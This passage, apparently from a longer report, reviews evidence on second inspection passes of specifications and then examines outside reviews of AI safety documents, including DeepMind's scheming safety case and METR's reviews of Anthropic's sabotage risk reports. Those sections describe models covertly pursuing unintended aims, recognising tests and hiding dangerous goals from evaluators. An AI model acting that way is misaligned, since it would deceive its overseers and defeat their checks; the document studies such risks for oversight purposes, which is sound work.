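A second pass over the ward's specification might take three reviewers four hours each and delay the project by a week or two. In the defect model, it finds about half as many defects as the first pass, but that figure depends on an assumed detection rate. Few researchers have run second passes and measured the results. Researchers concluded from one of the two most relevant experiments that a second pass is usually worth the effort, and from the other that it may not be. Much of the disagreement arises because they compared the second pass with different things.

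### Students and a requirements document

*Investigating the effect of a second software inspection cycle* (Biffl, Halling and Kohle, 2000) describes the closest test of the two-pass rule so far. Thirty-one teams of students inspected a software requirements document, then inspected it again with the defects found in the first pass removed. The researchers concluded that the results "strongly support considering re-inspection" as a way to improve quality.

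*Investigating the Cost-Effectiveness of Reinspections in Software Development* (Biffl, Freimut and Laitenberger, 2001) used the experiment to assess whether the benefits of the second pass exceeded its costs. The second pass had significantly lower benefits and net gain than the first, but its net gain was still positive for most teams, even under conservative assumptions about costs and benefits. The net gain depended heavily on the number of major defects.

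Nalbant (2005), in *An Evaluation of the Reinspection Decision Policies for Software Code Inspections*, gives a formula that shows why major defects matter so much. Suppose the first pass found D defects, M of them major, and the second is expected to find D₂ more. Let s₁ and s₂ be the hours of later work saved by finding a major and a minor defect, and C the hours that the second pass takes. The net benefit is then

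(D₂/D) × [Ms₁ + (D − M)s₂] − C.

If the ward's first pass found 4 major defects and 16 minor ones, and each major defect found saves ten hours and each minor one saves one, the pass saved 56 hours. A second pass that finds 10 more defects, with the same proportion of major ones, should save 28 hours. It takes 12 hours, so the hospital gains 16. If none of those 10 defects were major, the second pass would save only 10 hours and the hospital would lose 2.

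For a safety-relevant specification, this calculation probably undervalues the second pass, because it counts hours of work but not injuries. It also assumes that major defects are as common among later findings as among earlier ones. That assumption can be badly wrong. In Calboreanu's audits, all the high-severity defects turned up in the fourth pass or later.

The student experiment could overstate or understate how much a second pass finds. Students may miss more defects than professionals would, which leaves more for a second pass to find. But the same teams read the document twice, and new readers might have noticed defects that the original readers had stopped seeing. Removing known defects from an exercise also probably introduces fewer new ones than a busy author's repairs would, so the experiment is better evidence about missed defects than about those introduced by repairs. Several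 papers draw on these 31 teams and should count as one experiment.

### Eighty-eight inspections at Lucent

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a study of professional developers. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) followed a project at the telecommunications company Lucent for 18 months. The developers were writing a compiler for colleagues who programmed telephone exchanges. It had more than 55,000 lines of new code, which they inspected in units of about 300 lines.

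For each of 88 inspections, the researchers randomly chose the team size (one, two or four reviewers), whether one team or two inspected the unit, and, if there were two, whether the author had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team began. They also drew the reviewers at random, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers, and nobody served on both teams for the same unit. They left out two teams of four because that would have been too expensive.

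The table shows which arrangement found more defects per thousand lines. "No difference" means any difference was too small to be statistically significant.

| Arrangements compared | Inspections | Found more |
|---|---|---|
| One team of one, or one team of two | 7 and 26 | Team of two |
| One team of two, or one team of four | 26 and 13 | No difference |
| One team of one, or two teams of one | 7 and 23 | Two teams |
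| One team of two, or two teams of two | 26 and 19 | No difference |
| Two reviewers together, or separately | 26 and 23 | No difference |
| Four reviewers together, or in two pairs | 13 and 19 | No difference |

The last two rows show that splitting a fixed number of reviewers into two teams gained nothing. The student experiment addressed a different question, whether to add a second pass or stop after the first. A hospital with money for four reviewers should consider these rows when deciding whether to split them into teams, but the rows don't show that it could save money by hiring only two.

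The fourth row is harder to reconcile with the two-pass rule, because there the second pair really was extra and still made no detectable difference. This is surprising because the two teams' findings hardly overlapped, so the second pair should have raised the total number of defects found.

Chance may explain why no difference showed up between inspections by one team and by two. Reviewers found a median of 12 true defects per thousand lines, or about four in an average unit, and the study compared different units, some of which contained far more defects than others. A second team could have found one or two more defects per unit without the difference showing up. The researchers' earlier simulations suggested that five inspections of each type could be enough to reveal a fairly small difference. But the simulated units contained about 16 to 32 defects each on average, and nobody knows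 how many the real ones had.

Comparing two teams on the same unit avoids part of this problem. In the four inspections where a second pair of reviewers read the code after repairs, the second pair did not consistently find fewer defects than the first, which suggests the first pass had missed many defects. In the five similar inspections with single reviewers, the second reviewer generally found fewer. These numbers are very small, as Porter and colleagues warn, but the four inspections fit the two-pass rule better than the study's overall conclusion does.

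Repairing defects between the two passes did not help the second team find more. It seemed to help two-reviewer teams only because they had worked this way early in the project, when most inspections were finding more defects. The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared inspections from the same period. Only nine inspections had repairs between passes, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The comparison also counted only the defects that teams found, so it could miss new defects introduced by repairs that nobody reviewed.

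The experiment also differs from a specification review because code is later tested, which catches some of what reviewers miss. Tests derived from a specification may all miss a wrong aim in it. The reviewers at Lucent had similar backgrounds and no checklists or assigned roles, so the second team had no new way of looking for defects. Porter and colleagues concluded that better methods of finding defects would help more than rearranging the reviewers. That is also a reason to give the ward's second pass to software engineers if pharmacists did the first.

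### Why four reviewers did no better than two

At Lucent, a larger first team was not a reasonable substitute for an expensive second pass. Reviewers in teams of four each found about as many defects while reading alone as reviewers in pairs did. Their findings overlapped so little that teams of four should have found many more defects than pairs, but they didn't.

The meetings where reviewers combined their lists seem to explain part of this. The larger teams rejected a higher share of the findings that members brought, and Porter and colleagues suspect that some of the rejected findings were real. A reviewer who has noticed something odd may give way when three colleagues see nothing wrong. The hospital could guard against this by keeping a list of rejected findings and giving it to the second team after that team has finished its own reading.

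Most findings deserved rejection, or at least a low priority. Only 18 percent of the issues recorded at the meetings were true defects. Another 60 percent concerned readability or coding style, and authors made no change for the remaining 22 percent. Sorting these issues adds work to every pass. Requiring a concrete case for each finding should reduce that work, since complaints about style rarely have one.

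### Twenty working days instead of ten

The main drawback of the second pass at Lucent was the delay. An inspection took a median of 22 person-hours per thousand lines, or six to seven for an average unit. The effort rose with the number of reviewers, but did not depend on whether they worked as one team or two, or whether the author made repairs between passes.

When two pairs of reviewers inspected a unit with repairs in between, a median of 20 working days passed between the author's request and the end of the last meeting, compared with about 10 for every other arrangement. The 20-day figure comes from only four inspections, and inspections by two single reviewers, also with repairs in between, took no longer than usual. Porter and colleagues were surprised by the delay and could not fully explain it.

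The developers offered a partial explanation. They normally saved repairs for quiet periods, but now had to schedule them so that the second team could start. They felt they were doing twice the work. The project dropped the arrangement in early 1995, partly because of the delay and partly because it had shown no benefit.

A delay like this matters more to organisations that review often. A typical software release for Lucent's telephone exchanges needed about 1,500 inspections, so an extra ten days on each could have tied up many people. A hospital that reviews one specification before building anything would face the delay once. An AI company that ships a major update every ten weeks would lose a fifth of each cycle if it had to repeat both passes for every release.

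The hospital could shorten the wait by booking the second team before the first has finished and keeping the author's diary clear between the two reviews. Running both teams at once is quicker still, and at Lucent two simultaneous teams took no longer than one, but then neither team sees the repairs.

### Ten teams on one document

Two older studies used many teams at once to inspect requirements documents, which are closer to a safety specification than code is. One of them, *N-Fold Inspection* (Martin and Tsai, 1990), proposed giving the same document to N separate teams and having a moderator collect their findings and remove duplicates. In a pilot study, ten teams inspected one requirements document. Each found only a small share of the known faults, and different teams mostly found different ones. Martin and Tsai judged the method cost-effective and thought it might suit software for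 critical missions.

In a pilot like this, nobody can be sure how many faults the document contains. *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents* (Schneider, Martin and Tsai, 1992) addressed this by planting a known number of faults of particular types in a document and giving it to nine teams. Again, detection was low and combining the teams' findings helped. Performance varied between teams, and some types of fault were harder to find than others. The planted faults may not resemble natural ones, and the researchers were testing a method they had invented.

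A second pass is more valuable when the first misses many defects and the two passes find few of the same ones. If separate teams each find a share p of the defects, and their chances of finding each defect are independent, the second team adds p(1 − p) to the total, which is 1 − p times as many defects as the first team found. If p is 30 percent, an invented figure, the second team adds 21 percent of all the defects, or 70 percent of the first team's yield for the same hours. If p is 90 percent, it adds only 9 percent, a tenth of the first team's yield.

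The gain shrinks as more teams join. If each team independently finds 30 percent of the defects, a third team adds about 15 percent of the total and a ninth adds less than 2 percent. Ten teams cost roughly ten times as much as one, so these studies do not conflict with the finding at Lucent that splitting a fixed number of reviewers gains nothing. They support paying for more reviewers when a missed fault could have severe consequences.

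Low overlap isn't confined to human reviewers, since most of the candidates from VeriSpec's five runs came up only once.

### Passes that continue until nothing turns up

In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) recorded how many passes their specifications needed. They built a benchmark in which AI agents must write a complete piece of software from a description of what it should do. AI models drafted the descriptions and hidden tests from existing open-source projects. An omission in a description could make an agent fail unfairly, and a weak test could let a faulty program pass.

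Each pass began with a coding agent building the software from the description. The reviewers then checked whether the tests had run properly on the agent's final work, whether the description stated everything the tests required, and whether the tests rejected deliberately broken programs. If the reviewers found a defect, the team repaired it and reviewed the task again. They stopped after the first clean pass, and the benchmark's creators then inspected the task themselves.

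Of the first 11 tasks, one needed a single pass, four needed two, five needed three and one needed four. Since the last pass was always the clean one, these numbers show how often each pass found something:

| Pass | Tasks reviewed | Tasks with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 10 |
| Second | 10 | 6 |
| Third | 6 | 1 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0 |

If the team had released each task after one pass and a repair, six of the 11 would have gone out with a defect that a second pass found. After another repair, a third pass found a defect in only one of those six, a framework for command-line programs, so most of the benefit came from the first two passes.

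This is encouraging for the two-pass rule, but the tasks reviewed are only loosely comparable to a written specification. The defects Yang and colleagues describe were mostly in the tests and the setup around them. In one task, the tests accepted a program that broke a stated ban on reading or writing files. In another, the tools supplied to the agent included the original software. The record also counts passes rather than defects, and it doesn't separate defects an earlier pass missed from those a repair introduced.

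Some outside evidence suggests that the released descriptions were usable. Yang and colleagues later tried 18 combinations of AI model and supporting software. For each of these 11 tasks, at least two combinations passed every hidden test, so no task was impossible, at least as far as its tests could show. The descriptions could still contain loopholes, because a program that exploits one can also pass the tests.

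Further passes cost little here because AI agents did most of the work. The authors' own inspection now takes one to two hours per task. A hospital whose reviewers are all human would pay much more to continue until a pass found no problems, and it couldn't predict the total cost in advance.

### Deciding after the first pass

An organisation could decide whether to make a second pass after seeing the results of the first. The simplest method is to compare the number of findings with the usual number for similar documents. An unusually high count suggests a poor document, and an unusually low one suggests a poor review. El Emam and Laitenberger point out that this method can send good documents back and let bad ones through. Nalbant notes that reviewers who know the limits may also stop once they have found an acceptable number. A hospital writing its first specification for an AI agent would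 have no usual number to compare against.

More careful rules use an estimate of the total number of defects, often from capture-recapture. Nalbant describes five:

| Rule | Re-inspect if |
|---|---|
| Share found | The first pass found less than a set share of the estimated defects |
| Defects left | More than a set number per page probably remain |
| Share within reach | The share found is too low, and a second pass would raise it enough |
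| Limit within reach | Too many defects remain, and a second pass would remove enough of them |
| Net benefit | The expected savings exceed the cost by a set margin |

Under the two "within reach" rules, a worse document can get less review. Suppose the ward's specification is allowed at most 5 remaining defects, and a second pass would find half of whatever remains. If 8 defects remain, the specification gets a second pass, which would leave 4. If 22 remain, it doesn't get one, because the 11 left afterward would still be too many. This makes sense only if the hospital sends such a document back to be rewritten.

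Nalbant compared rules of this kind in a simulation of code that went through inspection, testing and use, and recommended re-inspecting when the first pass had found less than 75 percent of the estimated major defects. Neither always re-inspecting nor never re-inspecting did best on cost, delay and quality taken together. This counts against a fixed minimum of two passes, but less strongly for a safety specification than for code. In the simulation, repairs never created new defects, which removes one of the two main reasons for a second pass. Testing also caught some of the defects that inspection missed. And Nalbant counted re-inspection as unplanned work that delays the project, whereas an organisation with a fixed minimum can plan for it.

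### How a wrong estimate decides the matter

An inaccurate estimate of the total number of defects doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. El Emam and Laitenberger give the example of an organisation that re-inspects a document if reviewers have found less than 57 percent of its defects. The document has 30 defects, and reviewers find 20. If the estimated total is 24, or 20 percent too low, the reviewers seem to have found 83 percent instead of 67. Both figures are above the threshold, so the organisation is right not to re-inspect.

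Much smaller errors in the estimate matter when the share found is closer to the threshold. If the reviewers had found 16 of the 30, or 53 percent, they should re-inspect. But an estimate of 28, only 7 percent too low, would raise the apparent share to just over 57 percent, and the document would pass without re-inspection.

Estimates are at their worst when reviewers find few defects. Suppose two reviewers of a short specification find four defects between them, with none in common. Chapman's formula then gives these results:

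| Found by each reviewer | Estimated total | Apparent share found | Decision at 57 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 50% | Re-inspect |
| 3 and 1 | 7 | 57.1% | Do not re-inspect |
| 4 and 0 | 4 | 100% | Do not re-inspect |

The four defects could be the same in every row, and only the split between the reviewers changes. In the last row, one reviewer found nothing, and the estimate is that no defects remain. That reviewer may have barely read the document, so a careless review can produce the most reassuring estimate.

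El Emam and Laitenberger's typical estimates from this formula were 57 to 93 percent too low in the simulated reviews where the two reviewers were least likely to find the same defect. Porter and colleagues hoped to use capture-recapture at Lucent but gave it up because reviewers often found completely different defects. Low overlap is common in the studies of second passes, so the estimates are least reliable where a second pass probably has the most to find.

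Biffl and Halling (2001), in *Investigating reinspection decision accuracy regarding product-quality and cost-benefit estimates*, used data from an experiment with a requirements document to test two types of rule for deciding whether to reinspect. Rules based on the document's estimated quality were especially sensitive to underestimates and let bad documents pass as good ones. Rules based on costs and benefits were less sensitive, so the researchers recommended using one as a second opinion.

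In the ward example, suppose the specification has 40 defects and the first pass found half of them, so the hospital should re-inspect. If the estimated total is only 34, the first pass appears to have found 59 percent, and the hospital would wrongly skip the second pass under the 57 percent rule. Nalbant describes a simple way to predict how many defects a second pass of the same length will find, which is to multiply the number found in the first pass by the estimated share still undiscovered. Here that gives about eight defects, which would save 23 hours at the earlier rates. The second pass takes 12 hours, so it is still justified under the net-benefit rule. But if the estimated total is 24, the predicted savings fall to about nine hours, and the hospital would wrongly skip the second pass under both rules.

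A second pass improves the estimate of the total number of defects. Biffl and Grossmann (2001), in *Evaluating the accuracy of defect estimation models*, combined the data from both passes by the 31 student teams. The best method of combining them gave estimates that were on average within 20 percent of the true total and never more than 40 percent off. But a modest error in the total can mean a large error in the number of defects remaining. If two passes have found 30 of 40 defects, an estimate that is 20 percent too low puts the total at 32, so two defects seem to remain instead of ten. The hospital also gets this better estimate only after the second pass, so the estimate can help it decide whether to do a third pass but not whether to skip the second.

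Threshold rules also work only if people follow them. El Emam and Laitenberger cite a report from the telephone company AT&T in which modules were not re-inspected even though the inspection data indicated that they should be. The report gives no reason. On the ward, a manager would have to ask for the extra pass after the first team had gone home and while the programmer was waiting to start. If both passes are already planned, the manager would instead have to justify cancelling one.

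## How far do current reviews of AI safety documents follow the three rules?

A few AI developers now let outsiders review their safety documents, and some of those reviews are public. In the best-documented cases, the reviewers were fairly independent of the authors. But they usually started after the developer had published the document or released the model, and only one review clearly included a second look at a revised text.

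### Six reviewers and DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that to do such harm, a model would have to both hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can and understand its own situation, for instance well enough to notice when someone is testing it. DeepMind used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

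In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws in that argument as external reviewers. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They first read the safety case separately and wrote down their concerns, which made groupthink less likely. Two of them then each checked the logic of every step in one branch of the argument and criticised the other's work. The team also worked out for itself how the model could cause harm, and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that a safety case does not justify deployment.

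The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In a separate paper, DeepMind described it as harm serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers couldn't test the claim without a threshold, so they set their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. A ward specification that banned "serious overdoses" without giving a dose would have the same defect.

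The reviewers also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which DeepMind inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth. DeepMind labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph saying that oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies. They countered with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. They also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

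Knight Capital is a weak example because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold. Both cases were also accidents, and DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate harm, but the inference would still fail. Both depended on access to a system where one bad change could spread quickly. A model with such access might do the same damage on purpose before anyone noticed, even if it were not very good at hiding.

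Barrett and colleagues also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

This review was much more thorough than the one by the Nimrod's independent adviser, and the reviewers' independence seems to have helped. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and commented on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them. The reviewers did have a stake in their method, because one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped to develop Assurance 2.0, the framework the team used and recommends.

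The review appeared about ten months after DeepMind's June 2025 document describing Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it was too late to influence the original safety case. In a draft, DeepMind could have defined severe harm in a sentence and then chosen tests to match. The reviewers also spent much of their time reconstructing hazard analyses and system descriptions that they had not received. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing material. (They could not establish whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for deployment, and some of the gaps matter less if it was research.)

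The reviewers made one pass. If DeepMind narrowed its premise to deliberate harm, someone would have to check whether the rest of the argument still followed and whether another safety case covered accidents.

### METR's second look at the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic has worked much more closely with its reviewers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on drafts of the report. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) together with METR's review and an internal one. METR therefore saw the report before the public did, but the models it covered were already in use.

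METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is the best example of a second look. Anthropic's report covers the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage something in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report on 10 February, according to the changelog of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026), and METR's review officially began the next day. METR sent Anthropic a draft of its criticisms on 25 February, received a revised report on 3 March, and submitted an updated review on 4 March.

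Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. One was that Anthropic's argument dealt mainly with dangerous goals that arise through reinforcement learning, when such goals might also arise earlier in training. METR kept other objections. For example, it remained uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from its tests, partly because the model might recognise the tests as artificial.

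METR says its second review mostly removes material from the first, and its list of differences includes no new issue. The same people finished the update within about a day. This suggests they checked whether the repairs answered their complaints, which is one kind of re-inspection, but did not search the whole document again for things they had missed. METR recommends in its summary of the two reviews (2026) that readers use the first, which covers the report as Anthropic originally supplied it. Because both are published, readers can see what changed in response to criticism.

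METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model. An equally good review at that point might have reached a less reassuring conclusion, and it would have been more useful.

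### A survey with no answer below 50 percent

METR then reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI systems that could automate research. Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

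Five of them had originally answered differently. Three had said it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted only those five and then counted all of them as negative. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that one of the five never directly answered the question again. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. An employer that questions only the staff who gave worrying answers may influence them without meaning to.

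Another, simpler defect of the survey was that its most negative answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50 percent. All 16 respondents could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40 percent, which would hardly support the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model.

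METR (2026) also published two versions of this review, but the second does not count as a second pass because METR wrote it before Anthropic had revised the report. METR based it on changes it expected, such as a corrected account of the missing answer, and promised a further update if the actual revision affected its opinions.

### Access, money and a veto

For the Opus 4.6 review, METR received a draft of an internal review and the full report, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. It could question Anthropic's staff in a shared online channel, and it asked for clarification on more than two dozen points.

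In response to some of the replies, METR withdrew or downgraded issues even though the report had not changed. That would be a mistake in reviewing a specification, but it is more defensible for a risk report, where the main question is whether the conclusion is true. METR also labelled these issues so that readers could identify them. Still, public readers have to trust METR's judgment that the missing explanation was a good one.

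Neither of METR's two full reviews from early 2026 states who paid for it. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Beth Barnes of METR has written that it had not accepted payment from leading AI companies for running evaluations. This largely avoids the problem of the contractor who hopes for another fee. But METR still needs the companies' cooperation, so it has some reason not to offend them.

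The main limit on METR's independence was Anthropic's right to veto publication of both reviews. Anthropic did not use the veto, though it had METR reword one minor point about the training of Opus 4.6 for confidentiality reasons. METR could tell people throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to conceal. The published criticism is blunt enough to suggest that METR did not hold back much, but a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften criticism without being asked.

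Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers changed during 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under the old terms when they reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic later announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

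METR had much fuller access and reached a more pointed conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models covered by the August report was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The August report described the models as of 15 July. Anthropic may have heard the criticism earlier in private, but it became public only when METR's review came out on 5 November, almost four months after that date.

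Greater access also made it harder for METR to show its evidence. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected. DeepMind's reviewers, by contrast, could publish whatever they found but saw little that was not already public.

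### When Anthropic must call in outsiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report both covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over its threshold for automating AI research and, in its public version, leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the risk. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also ask for a review. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Trust had not done so for the August report, so METR's reviews of that report went beyond what the policy required.

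The first condition does not require a review if Anthropic underestimates a model and wrongly concludes that it is below the threshold, even though a review might correct the mistake. METR's doubts about the early warning threshold show that informed outsiders can disagree with the company about such matters. The trust's power to request a review helps if the trust uses it.

The rules on who may review are stricter. Reviewers need experience of how tests of AI models can mislead. Reviewers, their superiors and their organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and reviewers and their superiors may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. The policy rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers must protect confidential information but are otherwise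 free to publish, so a formal review under this policy would not be subject to a general veto.

The policy is weaker on timing. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a risk report before it goes to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism will often arrive after the executives have approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board's own review. The policy does not require a second review of a revised report. A new report is due every three to six months, but by then the models and much of the text may be different.

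### A threshold with two meanings

The policy is itself a safety-relevant specification, and readers have found at least one serious ambiguity in it. Version 3.0, from February 2026, set the threshold for automated research partly by whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which could mean either doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers.

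The difference is large because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers, so progress might speed up much less. Five weeks later, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress. In the current version's example, more computing power and better methods together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, and double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

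An adversarial review of the draft could well have caught this ambiguity, because a reader who did not already know the intended meaning could have found it without any secret information. Anthropic fixed it quickly, but for those five weeks two people could have disagreed about whether the same model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between late February and early July. The policy provides for outsiders to check about once a year whether the company has followed its procedures, but that check does not examine the rules themselves.

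### OpenAI's Model Spec and release reviews

The best-documented outside criticism of OpenAI's Model Spec also came after publication. Zhang and colleagues criticized the April 2025 version, and Xie and colleagues criticized the August 2026 one. Publishing the document lets anyone attack it, including people OpenAI would never have thought to hire. But it is unclear whether OpenAI reran the critics' cases on the October rewrite, or whether outsiders attacked a draft of it.

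OpenAI has since announced more formal reviews of its models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These two reviews resemble the staged assessments of IEC 61511. The first matters because a model with access to a company's internal systems can do harm before any customer uses it. A safety case that is approved at the first review and then revised for the second would also get two passes.

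That depends on who reviews and what they may question. OpenAI's own staff could carry out both reviews with little independence from management. The reviewers could also take the Model Spec as given and check only whether the model follows it, but then they would miss contradictions like the one about commenting broken code. And a review can stop a release only if someone acts on it. OpenAI did not act on its testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

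### Staff who talk to evaluators

Outside reviewers often need employees to tell them what a document leaves out. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how unclear the limits on these conversations can be.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about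 safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public accounts do not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict what its staff disclose, even to a trusted evaluator. But employees who are unsure what they may disclose will probably say less than they are allowed to, and the evaluator will not know what it missed. The developer and the evaluator could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, which staff may speak, about what, and through which channel. A shared channel like the one METR used at Anthropic keeps a record that protects both sides. But if managers can read it, staff who disagree with them also need a private way to reach the reviewers.

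### Speed, secrecy and scarce reviewers

Frequent model releases are a poor reason for developers to skip a check of the repairs, but a better reason to limit how often a new team searches the whole document again. METR produced its first draft on Opus 4.6 in two weeks, and its check of the revisions took about a day. Barrett and colleagues took three months, and Anthropic may publish its next risk report after the same interval. But Barrett and colleagues worked one day a week. Six people working full time could do four person-months of work in about three weeks, if they could divide it evenly.

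Secrecy is a stronger objection, because a full risk report may describe training methods that competitors want to copy or safeguards that attackers want to evade. METR's recent work suggests that reviewers can still see confidential evidence but cannot pass it on. Readers then have to rely on the reviewers' judgement, so the reviewers' independence matters more. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers should at least state that confidential evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

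The shortage of reviewers is probably the hardest constraint to remove. METR reviewed all of the Anthropic reports described here, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). If METR tends to overlook some kind of flaw, several companies' documents may share it. The six people with desks at Anthropic may also come to see things as its staff do. Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, which should help if they look at the same questions as METR. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also includes a review by Claude, but a company's own model adds little independence.

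Reviewers without specialist knowledge could do some of this work. Several of DeepMind's reviewers had never worked on a safety case before, and a reviewer can notice that "severe harm" has no definition without knowing how Gemini was trained. People like them could challenge the definitions and logic of a draft while it is still easy to change, which would leave the few specialists with inside access more time to examine the evidence.

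The table compares the cases with the three rules. All the reviewers named in it are outsiders.

| Document | Timing of the review | Limits on independence | Passes | Not public or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind safety case | After publication | Few; DeepMind commented on a draft | One | Whether DeepMind used it to decide on deployment |
| Anthropic pilot report, 2025 | Before publication, after the models' release | METR needs Anthropic's cooperation | At least one, from drafts | Redacted passages |
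| Anthropic report on Opus 4.6 | After publication and release | Anthropic could veto METR's review | Two, the second mainly on repairs | Five passages and private replies |
| Anthropic February report, research section | After release | Anthropic could veto METR's review | One, plus a forecast of repairs | Full survey and follow-up conversations |
| Anthropic August report, misalignment section | Review published two months later | Anthropic could veto METR's review | One | Internal version of the report |
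| Anthropic August report, research section | Review published almost three months later | Anthropic could redact METR's review | One | Much of METR's evidence |
| OpenAI Model Spec | After publication | Few for outside researchers | One for each version tested | Any outside review of drafts |
| OpenAI safety cases | Before staff use and before release | Unclear | Unclear | Who reviews, and who checks repairs |
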